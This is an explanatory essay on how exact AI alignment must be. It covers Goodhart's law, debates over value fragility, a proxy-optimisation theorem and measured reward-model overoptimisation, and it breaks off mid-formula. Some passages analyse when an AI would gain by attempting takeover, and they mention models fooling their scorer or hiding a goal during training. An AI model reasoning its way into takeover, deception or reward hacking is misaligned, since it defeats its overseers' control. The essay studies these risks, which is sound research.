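# How exact must AI alignment be? Precision, adversaries and the difficulty of the problem

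## Two views of what makes alignment hard

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, or at least to behave safely. The research field grew out of a worry that future systems, more capable than people at most things, might pursue something nobody asked for and be hard to stop. People in the field disagree widely about how difficult the task is. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how well today's training methods will work on stronger systems, but much of it is about what kind of task alignment is. One view is that many details have to be exactly right, and one mistake can ruin the outcome. The other is that an imperfect system is good enough, as long as it remains so under whatever pressure it faces.

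How exact alignment must be depends on what counts as success, and definitions differ. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns only motive, so a shopping assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes the operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned. *Difficulty of AI alignment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines alignment more broadly, as the whole problem of creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". By that standard, a well-meaning system that causes a catastrophe by mistake is a failure. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* considers two goals together: avoiding a takeover by AI systems that flagrantly goes against the intentions and interests of the people who design or use them, and gaining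 access to the main benefits of AI that is vastly better than people at thinking. Because these standards differ, two people can agree about what an AI system will do and still disagree about how difficult alignment is.

### Proxies and optimisation pressure

Designers give a machine a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, because they cannot give it their intentions directly. People often rely on proxies, and Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. For an AI system, the proxy might be a written goal or a score that another program has learned to assign.

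A proxy can work well for years under little optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a process searches for options that score highly on some measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once something optimises it hard. *Goodhart's Curse* recounts that IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code. Paying this way makes the number of lines an even worse guide to useful work than it was before.

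An AI can exploit flaws without malice. *Goodhart's Curse*, whose title was coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares a powerful AI to a genie that finds every loophole in a wish simply because very high scores tend to lie there. A more powerful AI searches more options, so it can find smaller loopholes. An adversarial optimiser is any process whose search finds and exploits flaws in a system, whether or not it intends harm. Examples include a burglar trying door handles and a training procedure that keeps whatever behaviour scores best, including behaviour that fools the scorer.

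### The exactness view

On the exactness view, alignment succeeds only if many details are right, because small errors can ruin the result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the reasoning in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), although he rejects the conclusion. He finds this reasoning in the background of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The argument runs roughly as follows. Methods like today's will produce AI systems whose motivations are not exactly right. The world such a system most wants has almost no value by human lights (researchers call this claim value fragility). A superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, could take over the world and optimise hard for what it wants, so the future ends up nearly worthless.

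That argument doesn't depend on the size of the original mistake, so reports of good behaviour do little to answer it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still expresses great worry about later ones. These views are consistent because an error can be harmless in a weak system but disastrous in one strong enough to push it to an extreme. The worry is greater if people get only one attempt at aligning the first AI capable of irreversible disaster (the "first critical try"). One of the meanings of "difficult" that Arbital lists fits this worry well: after all feasible effort, there remains a worrying chance that the solution contains a land mine.

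A toy calculation shows why a long list of requirements is bad news. Suppose that 20 independent details must all be right, and that designers get each one right with probability 0.95. The chance that everything is right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Designers who get each detail right 95% of the time still fail overall nearly two times in three. To succeed overall 95% of the time, they would have to get each detail right about 99.7% of the time.

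The 20 and the 0.95 are invented, so 0.36 is not an estimate. It is more useful to see how much the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 independent details, all needed, no repair | 0.36 |
| The 20 details stand or fall together | 0.95 |
| The system survives one wrong detail | 0.74 |
| The system survives two wrong details | 0.92 |
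| Designers catch and fix half of the errors in time | 0.60 |
| Designers catch and fix nine errors in ten in time | 0.90 |

Independence means that an error in one detail carries no information about errors in the others. The details may well not be independent. If a system learns one good general notion of what people want, it could get most of them right, and the calculation would then greatly underestimate the chance of success. Dependence can also lower that chance. If no two of the errors ever occurred together, one of them would always occur (20 times 0.05 is 1), and success would be impossible.

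The requirement that all the details be right matters at least as much. If the system can survive one wrong detail, its chances double, and if it can survive two, they rise above 90%. So besides showing that alignment has many parts and that designers make mistakes, an advocate of exactness needs to show that the parts cannot compensate for one another and that nobody will fix the mistakes in time.

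### The contest view

On the contest view, alignment only has to be good enough to withstand or outpace whatever optimises against it. A flaw does no harm until something finds it. How good alignment must be therefore depends on how strong the search for flaws is, how well the system resists it, and how quickly people fix what breaks.

Carlsmith gives one argument that this standard is reachable. He grants that nearly right values would not be good enough in a system that people leave to optimise the whole future without correction, but he thinks nobody should build such a system. In his view, the aim should be AI systems that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to go rogue. These systems need to behave safely on the dangerous inputs they actually meet, which are a much smaller set than all possible inputs. He compares them to image classifiers, which misclassify some pictures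 that would never fool a person but can still be reliable enough for real use. He still thinks that relying on strangely motivated, smarter-than-human systems to refuse power is extremely dangerous, and he wants any period of doing so to be short.

Another argument is that people could keep any optimiser from becoming vastly stronger than its overseers. A comment on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), an essay on the difference between building AI to be useful and building it to resist attack, describes two ways this could happen. Systems somewhat smarter than humans could make people more capable too, as the Internet did. Or people could solve alignment for a small step up in intelligence, and the resulting systems could help design the next ones. Neither route requires perfection at any stage, but both depend on capabilities rising gradually enough for the overseers to keep up. The commenter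 says they would be much less optimistic if capabilities jumped suddenly.

The contest view can be pessimistic too, because a contest can be unwinnable. Willison (2024) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on the effort to protect image classifiers against deliberately misleading pictures. The objective is very simple (give the picture its original label), but by Carlini's count researchers wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress.

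The toy calculation for this view starts from a system that is very nearly perfect. One input in a million makes it misbehave. If something tries inputs at random, the chance of hitting at least one bad input in n tries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

If a flaw appears on one in a million random requests, a thousand requests have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it, a million have about a 63% chance, and three million have about a 95% chance. A service that handles a million random requests a day would run into the flaw on most days, even without an attacker.

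Those figures assume that each try is an independent draw from the same pool, with the same small share of bad inputs. They also assume that nobody repairs anything between tries and that a failed try doesn't help in choosing the next one.

The first assumption a capable opponent breaks is that the search is blind. As an extreme case, suppose a million inputs are laid out in a row, exactly one is bad, and each try reveals which side the bad one lies on. Each try then halves the remaining candidates, so 20 tries are enough, since 2^20 is just over a million. Real systems seldom give such generous hints, but they often give weaker ones, such as a score that rises as the searcher gets closer or an answer that becomes unstable near a weak spot. A directed search uses these hints to focus its tries where flaws are likely, so the rarity of a flaw indicates very little about how hard it is to find.

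### Where the views meet

The same arithmetic shows how the two views are compatible. If something searches hard enough for flaws, even a rare one is likely to cause a failure, so alignment must be close to exact just to withstand the search.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant makes this case in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) with two small models. In one, a single draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts draws below −4). But if you choose the largest of a million draws, it is almost certain to exceed 4.

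His other model is more revealing about precision. A search draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner lies near 0 or near 1, at almost even odds. With ten thousand draws, it lies near 1 practically every time, because that end is slightly further away; the odds against the other end are about a billion to one. If the reference point moves by just 0.002, to 0.501, the odds with ten draws hardly change, but with ten thousand draws the winner almost always lies near 0 instead of 1. Garrabrant stresses that any optimisation, not only an adversary's, amplifies small errors and small probabilities in this way.

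Strong optimisation doesn't always wreck a proxy. *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of a proxy and a target that are positively correlated and jointly normal. In that case, picking the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high target value, and will probably get a very high one. According to the article, nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. Garrabrant's models show that tiny errors can matter enormously under optimisation pressure, but they don't show whether the errors in a given AI system are of that sort.

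The two views also connect if people need precision to avoid creating an adversary they would lose to. The commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* who hoped that overseers could keep pace argues that the plan is to avoid creating a powerful adversarial optimiser at all, and that this takes very low failure rates early on, before any adversary exists. A random failure at that stage could produce the adversary, which would then make the failure hard to correct. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* likewise holds that building an AI that isn't an adversary takes scrutiny similar to the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail.

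### Three questions

Not every error is fatal. Buying apples for someone who prefers oranges only means a second trip to the shop. Based on the table above, counting flaws seems less useful than asking how many could each ruin the outcome alone, and whether other parts of the system would make up for the rest.

Heavy use, a person with a grudge, or the system's own planning may find these gaps. The strength of the search matters, but so does whether it adapts to countermeasures. Unlike wear and tear, some searchers respond to a closed gap by looking for another. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* describes prison guards who start watching the prisoners at work in office block 17, so the prisoners who meant to dig a tunnel there dig it in block 18 instead.

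The difficulty of alignment also depends on whether people can repair flaws in time. In a debate that the essay quotes, the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun said that one would have to be "rather incompetent" to lack a mechanism for adding new terms to an AI's objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. The essay replies that patching works when nothing is actively working against the repair. By the time the owners of an insecure government computer notice something odd, the intruder is already inside and acting against them. After the first sign of trouble, a working fix has to take less time than the damage takes to become irreversible. Developers can recover from many mistakes if the flaws appear early and do little harm, but from none if the flaws stay hidden until the damage is permanent.

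## A future built from slightly wrong values

Much of the exactness view rests on value fragility, the claim that a future shaped by slightly wrong values would lose nearly all its worth. In his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.

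In Yudkowsky's best-known example, a mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach. A person would call this a terrible mistake, but the mind has no reason to agree, because it lacks the value that makes endless repetition bad. Yudkowsky doesn't expect intelligence to make up for the missing value. A machine that maximises some goal needs novelty while it is still looking for good options, but after enough looking it does best by repeating the best one it found. He thinks wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give humans.

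He has two more examples. One mind values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them, so it fills the future with imaginary triumphs. Another makes genuine discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is conscious to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure this is possible.)

Each example drops a whole component of human values. Yudkowsky claims that several components are critical in this way, and he says outright that some losses would not be fatal. The popular version of his claim, that any error at all ruins everything, is stronger, though he has come close to it at times. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes his claim that if an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness begins to mutate, the value of what the AI creates falls off rapidly. The boredom example gives that claim little support,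 since a small change to a definition needn't delete a whole idea. People also disagree about boredom. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeats the best experience, or with lives spent in a machine that feeds people pleasant illusions.

*Value is Fragile* contains surprisingly little about AI. Yudkowsky uses a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible, to illustrate a future with the wrong values. But he doesn't predict that anyone will build one, or estimate how hard it would be to give an AI the right values. He also doesn't fully argue that value is fragile. He says a proper defence would take him back through 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and that he is only delivering the conclusion.

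### Forgotten nostrils

The researcher Katja Grace replied in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) that the usual examples all involve someone writing down a description of value and leaving something out. She compares this to describing a face in words and forgetting to mention nostrils. A program that learns about faces from photographs also makes mistakes, but it seldom leaves out nostrils, and most of the faces it generates look very much like faces. She expects values learned from many examples of human flourishing to be wrong in a similarly mild way. She thinks even a written description might come close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years. She grants that neither method would produce exactly human values. She also thinks a lot depends on whether people can correct an AI faster than it gains influence.

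Her comparison works well for a program that draws typical faces, but it is less reassuring about one that searches for the most facelike picture possible. A commenter on her essay suggested finding the image that triggers a cat classifier most strongly and checking whether it looks like a cat. The commenter also quoted researchers who had tried something similar. They adjusted an image to make a network's artificial neurons fire as strongly as possible, and got noise and meaningless fine patterns. An AI that maximises its learned model of value is doing something more like this than like drawing a typical face.

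*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on why classifiers fail on deliberately misleading inputs, describes a network that researchers trained to tell apart points from two nested spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network was almost always right, but the boundary it learned crossed one sphere or the other in places, so it would misclassify some points. Random sampling rarely finds these points, but a directed search can.

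Grace's comparison supports only the conclusion that, in ordinary situations, learning from examples probably avoids the gross omissions in Yudkowsky's thought experiments. Most of the argument in the comments on her essay was about a separate question, whether such learning is good enough for a system that searches hard for extreme situations.

### How far off is "slightly wrong"?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said in the top-rated comment that Grace had answered an oversimplified argument. Calling values "slightly wrong" requires a way to measure the distance between value systems, and nobody knows which measure is relevant. Two descriptions of a good future may seem nearly identical to a person but be far apart in an AI's internal representation. An AI may also treat two futures as nearly equivalent when people would consider one a disaster. Wentworth added that human values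 are certainly fragile under many mathematically simple measures of distance.

Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, answered that machine learning seems really good at learning distances. Learned systems handle vision and speech recognition fine, even though simple hand-written rules for either task would be very fragile. He attributed the failures of image classifiers to limited data. If a system had pictures from many more conditions, along with touch and sound, and could act on the world and observe the results, he would expect it to form roughly the same concept of a tree that people have, though perhaps without Christmas trees.

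Wentworth was willing to accept this about trees but didn't expect it to carry over to values. The things in pictures form clusters in the physical world, and learning those clusters helps a system predict its surroundings. Values depend partly on what someone would want in situations that never arise, and he saw no comparable pressure on a system to learn those preferences correctly.

Shah and Wentworth eventually traced their disagreement to the role of verification. Shah was predicting what would happen, and did not claim that anyone could check it. Wentworth thought a method that nobody can verify is useless for AI safety, because verification is the point of the work. He compared it to an engineer's duty to test a bridge design before building. Another commenter objected that the point is a good outcome, and that verification is only one way to make it more likely. One can agree with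 Shah about the most likely result and with Wentworth about how much to risk on it. If an unverified method has a 90% chance of working, it will probably be fine, but a 10% chance of failure is still too high when everyone's future depends on it.

Shah also rejected the plan that the fragility argument attacks, in which an AI guesses human values and then optimises for them. He wanted an AI that tries to help, as a personal assistant can without knowing their employer's deepest values. Wentworth replied that "trying to help" relies on ideas such as wanting and agency, which nobody knows how to formalise either.

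Later evidence on images supports Shah. Carstensen and Favila (2025) compared the distances between natural images inside 26 vision models with people's judgements of how similar the images look. The two aligned closely, most of all in models that also draw on language. In a related study, Frankland calls the internal spaces of vision networks "compelling, but imperfect, proxies". But Wentworth had already conceded the point for trees, so this evidence does little to resolve their disagreement.

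*Deep Value Benchmark* tests values and gets a less comfortable result. It shows a model a user who always prefers options that avoid harm and use formal language to options that favour justice and use informal language. The model then has to choose between a harm-avoiding option in informal language and a just one in formal language. If it inferred that the user cares about harm, it picks the informal option. Across nine models, the average rate of following the value was 0.30, where chance would give 0.5, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The user's choices fit both explanations equally well, so the models did not misread any evidence. But most people would probably assume that a preference about harm is more fundamental than one about tone. The models' choices did not reflect this sense of which difference is bigger, which Wentworth doubted that learning would supply.

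### Sensitive to which errors?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later reviewed the discussion and found it confused because people treated the fragility of value as a yes-or-no question. Turner treats fragility as a measure of sensitivity. Given a starting situation and some account of how events unfold from it, fragility is how much worse the outcome gets, by human standards, when one thing is changed. That depends on what is changed, since altering an AI's final goal directly is different from altering the training through which it learns one.

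Whether value is fragile also depends on the conditions that stay the same when the values are slightly changed. A superintelligent maximiser may wreck the future with a flawed goal that would do little harm in a system that picks at random among fairly good options. People who expect a single maximiser to gain power very fast will say that value is fragile, while those who expect many limited AI services, with people adjusting the incentives as they go, will say it isn't. They can disagree about this even if they agree completely about human values, and Turner thought that many of the commenters had done so.

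Turner also spelled out a step that Yudkowsky had left implicit. No course of action can serve every possible goal, so a future won't be optimised for human values unless something steers it that way. But a future that isn't optimised for human values needn't be worthless. To argue that it would be, Turner suggests that even a decent world by human standards uses resources that would serve most other goals better if used differently. This is plausible for a goal that always benefits from more matter and energy, but much less so for one that an AI can satisfy with few resources.

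Turner mentions a mathematical bound that shows how much the type of error matters. Suppose an AI perfectly maximises a learned score that never differs from the true value of a situation by more than ε. It may overrate the course it chooses by up to ε per time step and underrate the best one by up to ε, so it loses at most 2ε per step. Turner cites the bound as a weak guarantee, presumably because the losses add up, but the achievable value adds up too. If the best course is worth 100 per step and ε is 1, the AI still gets at least 98% of that value, however hard it optimises.

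Now suppose that the score is perfect for 999,999 futures out of a million, and that the remaining future is worth nothing but scores 101, just above the best future's correct score of 100. The average error is about 0.0001, far smaller than before. A maximiser nevertheless picks the worthless future. The second AI's values are much closer to the truth than the first's by average error, but much further from it by worst-case error. This illustrates Wentworth's point about distance. Maximising "slightly wrong values" is harmless if the error is small for every future the AI can reach, but possibly ruinous if the error is small only on average, and training mostly gives evidence about the average.

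Replying to the review, Wentworth still wanted to keep fragility separate from any particular story about AI. He suggested asking under which measures of distance human values are fragile, then letting each scenario determine which measure applies. For example, if one AI takes off quickly, outcomes are close when that AI treats them as similar, while if AI-run companies compete, outcomes are close when they produce similar profits.

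He also sketched a simple model. Let *u* be the true value of a world *W*, and let *W\** be the best possible world. Near *W\**,

u(W) ≈ u(W\*) + ½ (W − W\*)ᵀ H (W − W\*),

where *H*, the Hessian matrix, records how sharply *u* curves in each direction. In a flat direction, a sizeable error costs almost nothing. In a steep direction, a small one is expensive. For instance, let a world have just two features, *x* and *y*, with

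u = 100 − 50x² − 0.5y².

An AI that misses the best world by one unit of *y* produces a world worth 99.5, while one that misses by one unit of *x* produces a world worth 50. If laws or physical limits keep *x* at zero, an AI's views about *x* can be badly wrong without doing any damage. In this model, where *u* is steep is a question about human values, separate from the question of what an AI can change.

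Wentworth warned that his sketch has a very long list of problems. An important one here is that the formula only describes near misses, worlds close to the best one. An AI without boredom isn't aiming for such a world. If its goal omits *x* entirely, nothing keeps *x* near zero, and the AI will set *x* to whatever best serves its other aims. Curvature therefore describes the mild errors Grace had in mind much better than the missing components that worried Yudkowsky.

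### Several claims under one name

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents' values still differ slightly after each has thought them through, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will be poor by the other's. This leaves open whether slightly different people would still disagree after enough reflection, though he guesses that small variations on one person would often end up with the same values. It also leaves open whether real agents, however capable, will optimise that intensely.

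Carlsmith thinks this last assumption is a substantial one. It looks automatic for the paperclip maximiser because that example assumes an AI that always wants more resources, cares about the distant future as much as the present, and wants only one thing. Another AI might get 99% of what it wants from a tiny share of the universe. The paperclip maximiser's values are also very different from human values, rather than slightly different. Carlsmith suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It's far less clear how hard such a system would have to optimise before its behaviour became terrible.

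The claim that value is fragile is false for some pairs of values, because a future optimised for one can also be acceptable by the other. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a paperclip maximiser's universe, though the maximiser would not be satisfied with theirs. Someone who mainly wants there to be no suffering could accept a universe of paperclips. An agent that cares a little about how things go by another's standards may also leave room for the other's values while pursuing its own.

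The best general argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen is a version of Goodhart's law. True values and slightly wrong ones agree reasonably well over familiar cases, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where they may stop agreeing. If the two are unrelated there, the world that scores highest on the wrong values is, on average, no better than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter has little value. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it still needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

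Carlsmith points out in the same essay that the argument also proves more than its supporters want. It applies to any difference in values, however small, and to humans as well as machines. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure would each regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. Anyone who fully accepted the reasoning would trust only their present self, since even reading a book might change their values. Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He thinks that plenty of humans would do far more good with the future than an AI that filled it with paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values aren't disastrous even under extreme optimisation, so an argument about AI has to show that an AI's values would differ from ours in a worse way, not just that they wouldn't match ours exactly.

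### When fragility bears on takeover

Carlsmith then considers three situations, with different results. In the first, a superintelligence has already taken over the world, and he asks how good a future it will make. Fragility matters directly here, and this was Yudkowsky's original subject.

In the other two, the AI has not taken over and might or might not try. A simplified version of Carlsmith's framework makes the difference easy to see. Give the AI's own ideal future a value of 1 by its standards, and a failed takeover a value of 0. A future that humans run is worth *N* to it, and an attempted takeover succeeds with probability *p*. If the AI has no scruples about the methods, an attempt is worthwhile whenever

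p > N.

When takeover is extremely easy, *p*, the probability that it succeeds, might be 0.999. The AI then gains by trying even if a human-run future would give it 99% of everything it wants, so its incentive hardly depends on the fragility of value. Carlsmith observes that a very virtuous superintelligence could face the same incentive, unless it objected to taking over as such. Yudkowsky has described one approach to alignment as building an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and can therefore safely run everything, so an AI would be in charge even if that approach succeeded.

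When takeover is difficult, fragility matters again because it affects whether an AI would gain from attempting it. Suppose *p* is 0.1. An AI that gets 99% of what it wants from a human-run future has no reason to attempt takeover. But an AI that expects humans to optimise the future for values slightly unlike its own may expect to get only 1% of what it wants (*N* = 0.01), which makes a one-in-ten chance worth taking. People therefore have some influence over this incentive without making the AI's values more exact. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power could raise *N*, and an AI with mostly short-term aims might not care what humans do with the distant future.

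### From "fragile" to "hard"

Even if Yudkowsky is right that only a tiny fraction of possible value systems would produce a good future under strong optimisation, it doesn't follow that alignment is hard. In a comment beneath his essay, he compared people who hope for a good future without human values to people who are sure their lottery ticket will win, and summed up their problem as "big space, small target, poor aim". "Poor aim" is an additional premise. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the opposite comparison in a discussion of how likely a very good future is. Hardly any of the ways to shape metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because designers worked towards that target. We can't infer from the fragility of value how well AI developers can aim. That depends on what a system learns from its training and whether anyone can tell what it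 has learned, which are the questions Wentworth and Shah argued over.

To show that exact values are out of reach, one also has to argue that an AI's values will be fixed in one go, or will be uncorrectable by the time anybody notices an error. A different commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that most people will get a 12-digit phone number wrong if they hear it once and have to write it down from memory. If they write each digit as they hear it and ask the speaker to correct mistakes, they will nearly always get it right, even though all 12 digits still have to be exact. The fragility of values isn't enough by itself to show that an AI's values will be like the memorised number. That also depends on how fast AI systems gain power and whether they resist correction.

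Alignment could be hard even if value weren't fragile. Wei Dai, a commenter on Grace's essay, worried less about small errors than about people not knowing what their own values imply in unfamiliar situations, which may mean there is no finished set of values to aim for. Another commenter suggested that a model might learn to behave well in training only because this protects a quite different goal of its own. Grace's picture of slightly mistaken values wouldn't apply to such a model. Training corrects its behaviour, which is already good, so nothing keeps the hidden goal close to the intended one. That goal could be unacceptable even if a wide range of goals would be acceptable.

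## What happens when a flawed measure is optimised

The damage a flawed measure does depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose that people want two goods, x and y, that there are 10 units to divide between them, and that the true value of a split is

ln x + ln y, with x + y = 10.

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as the amount of a good grows, and falls without limit as the amount shrinks towards zero. If the true value to people is ln x + ln y, the best way to split 10 units between the two goods is 5 and 5, worth ln 25 ≈ 3.22. An optimiser given the proxy 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y chooses 6 and 4, worth ln 24 ≈ 3.18. The proxy's weights are each off by a fifth, but people lose very little, only about 0.04.

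Now suppose the proxy is ln x alone. The optimiser keeps moving units from y to x. The true value is about −2.3 when y falls to 0.01 and about −6.9 when y falls to 0.0001, and it continues to fall without limit as y approaches zero.

Optimising the same proxy can increase the true value at first. If the world starts with 2 units of x and 8 of y, the true value is 2.77. It rises to 3.22 as x grows to 5, so anyone who stopped watching there would conclude that the proxy worked. The true value then falls, returning to 2.77 when x reaches 8 and dropping below that as x grows further.

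Leaving a good out of the measure isn't always ruinous, though. If the true value were √x + √y, the best split would be worth 4.47, and an optimiser that ignored y would still deliver √10 ≈ 3.16. That is a serious loss, but people would keep about 70% of the value, because having no y adds zero value rather than infinitely negative value.

### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an omission like this leads to unlimited loss. In its model, a human cares about L features of the world, called attributes, but can include only some of them in the robot's objective, the proxy. The human prefers more of every attribute, but increasing any of them uses up something scarce, and each has a minimum value. The robot changes the world little by little until the proxy is as high as possible.

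If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the resources this frees to raise one that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable, as in the square-root example, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. The theorem concerns the set of physically possible states that are at least as good as some level of utility u. Compactness here means roughly that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. If the set is compact for every u, and an attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor, then optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below u, however low u is. If the set isn't compact for some u, there is a proxy and a path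 along which the robot improves its score forever while utility keeps returning to u or better.

Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to make the condition true. The logarithm example satisfies it if ln x and ln y are the attributes, since neither has a lower bound. The theorem applies to an incomplete proxy whether it covers one attribute out of 1,000 or 999. This is the closest the mathematics comes to Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom.

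The paper's illustration is milder than the theorem. A designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer measures only revenue and engagement quality. True value rises at first, then falls below its starting level. But if no attribute can go below zero and the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, true value ends at about 14.1, which is still about 70% of the best possible total of 20, even though the proxy has become harmful.

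### Changing the proxy along the way

The theorem assumes the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee anything, because a robot that destroys a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in its score, can do great damage before the next check. In the worst case, the human does best to switch it off immediately.

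The outcome is better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never wastes resources and reduces one attribute only to increase another. The human can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. Near the current state, any gain in that proxy is also a real gain for the human. Once the world has changed enough that other attributes matter more, the human changes the proxy.

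Suppose the human in the logarithm example can name only one good at a time. With 2 units of x and 8 of y, an extra unit of x is worth more, so the human names x. If the human checks often, they can stop the robot near 5 and 5, which is the best possible split. Either proxy would have been ruinous if left in place. If the human doesn't check until x reaches 9, the value has dropped to ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and they have to name y to recover the lost value.

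The robot must therefore change the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and it must not interfere with their ability to change its objective. These assumptions about control remove much of the need for a complete list of attributes.

Another remedy is a robot that leaves all the attributes missing from its proxy unchanged. If the proxy is right for the other attributes, gains in the score are real gains. Combining this with regular updates leads to the best possible state, under certain conditions on how returns diminish and costs rise. But a robot can't easily avoid affecting things that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this remedy to remain hard to implement robustly.

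Economists have faced a similar problem with contracts, which rarely cover every eventuality. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that it is also routinely impossible to specify an AI's reward perfectly, and that designers should plan for this. One remedy it takes from economics is to leave a contract incomplete on purpose and renegotiate it when more information arrives.

### Measuring the rise and fall

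Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a learned model whose scores for an AI's outputs serve as the training signal. The reward model is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Asking people to judge enough heavily optimised answers would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

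They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To track the amount of optimisation they used KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far a probability distribution P has moved from an original distribution Q:

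D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

Here x runs over all possible answers, Q is how likely the original model was to give each one, and P is how likely each has become. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if a model that used to give two answers equally often now always gives one of them. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

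Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's flaws erode that benefit. Each method has its own values of α and β. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting their derivatives to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, where the gain is α²/(4β), and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

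Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gain from best-of-n sampling then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5, but getting there would take around 200 billion answers per question, so with these values nobody is likely to lose the whole gain through best-of-n sampling.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results beyond that range, up to n = 60,000.

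Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β under both methods. For best-of-n, halving β with α unchanged would double both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Optimising a language model with 6 billion parameters produced a smaller gain than optimising one with 1.2 billion, because the larger model was better to begin with, but both models' scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

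One question in the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was a sponge. Of 100, it was a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. So single questions don't follow the smooth curve of the averages, and the gold model is itself an imperfect measure of answer quality. The experiments measured the gap between two reward models, and any gap between the gold model and people's judgements adds to that.

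The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

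Gao and colleagues interpret their curves with a taxonomy of Goodhart's law by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero, then an answer with score s has an average true quality of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

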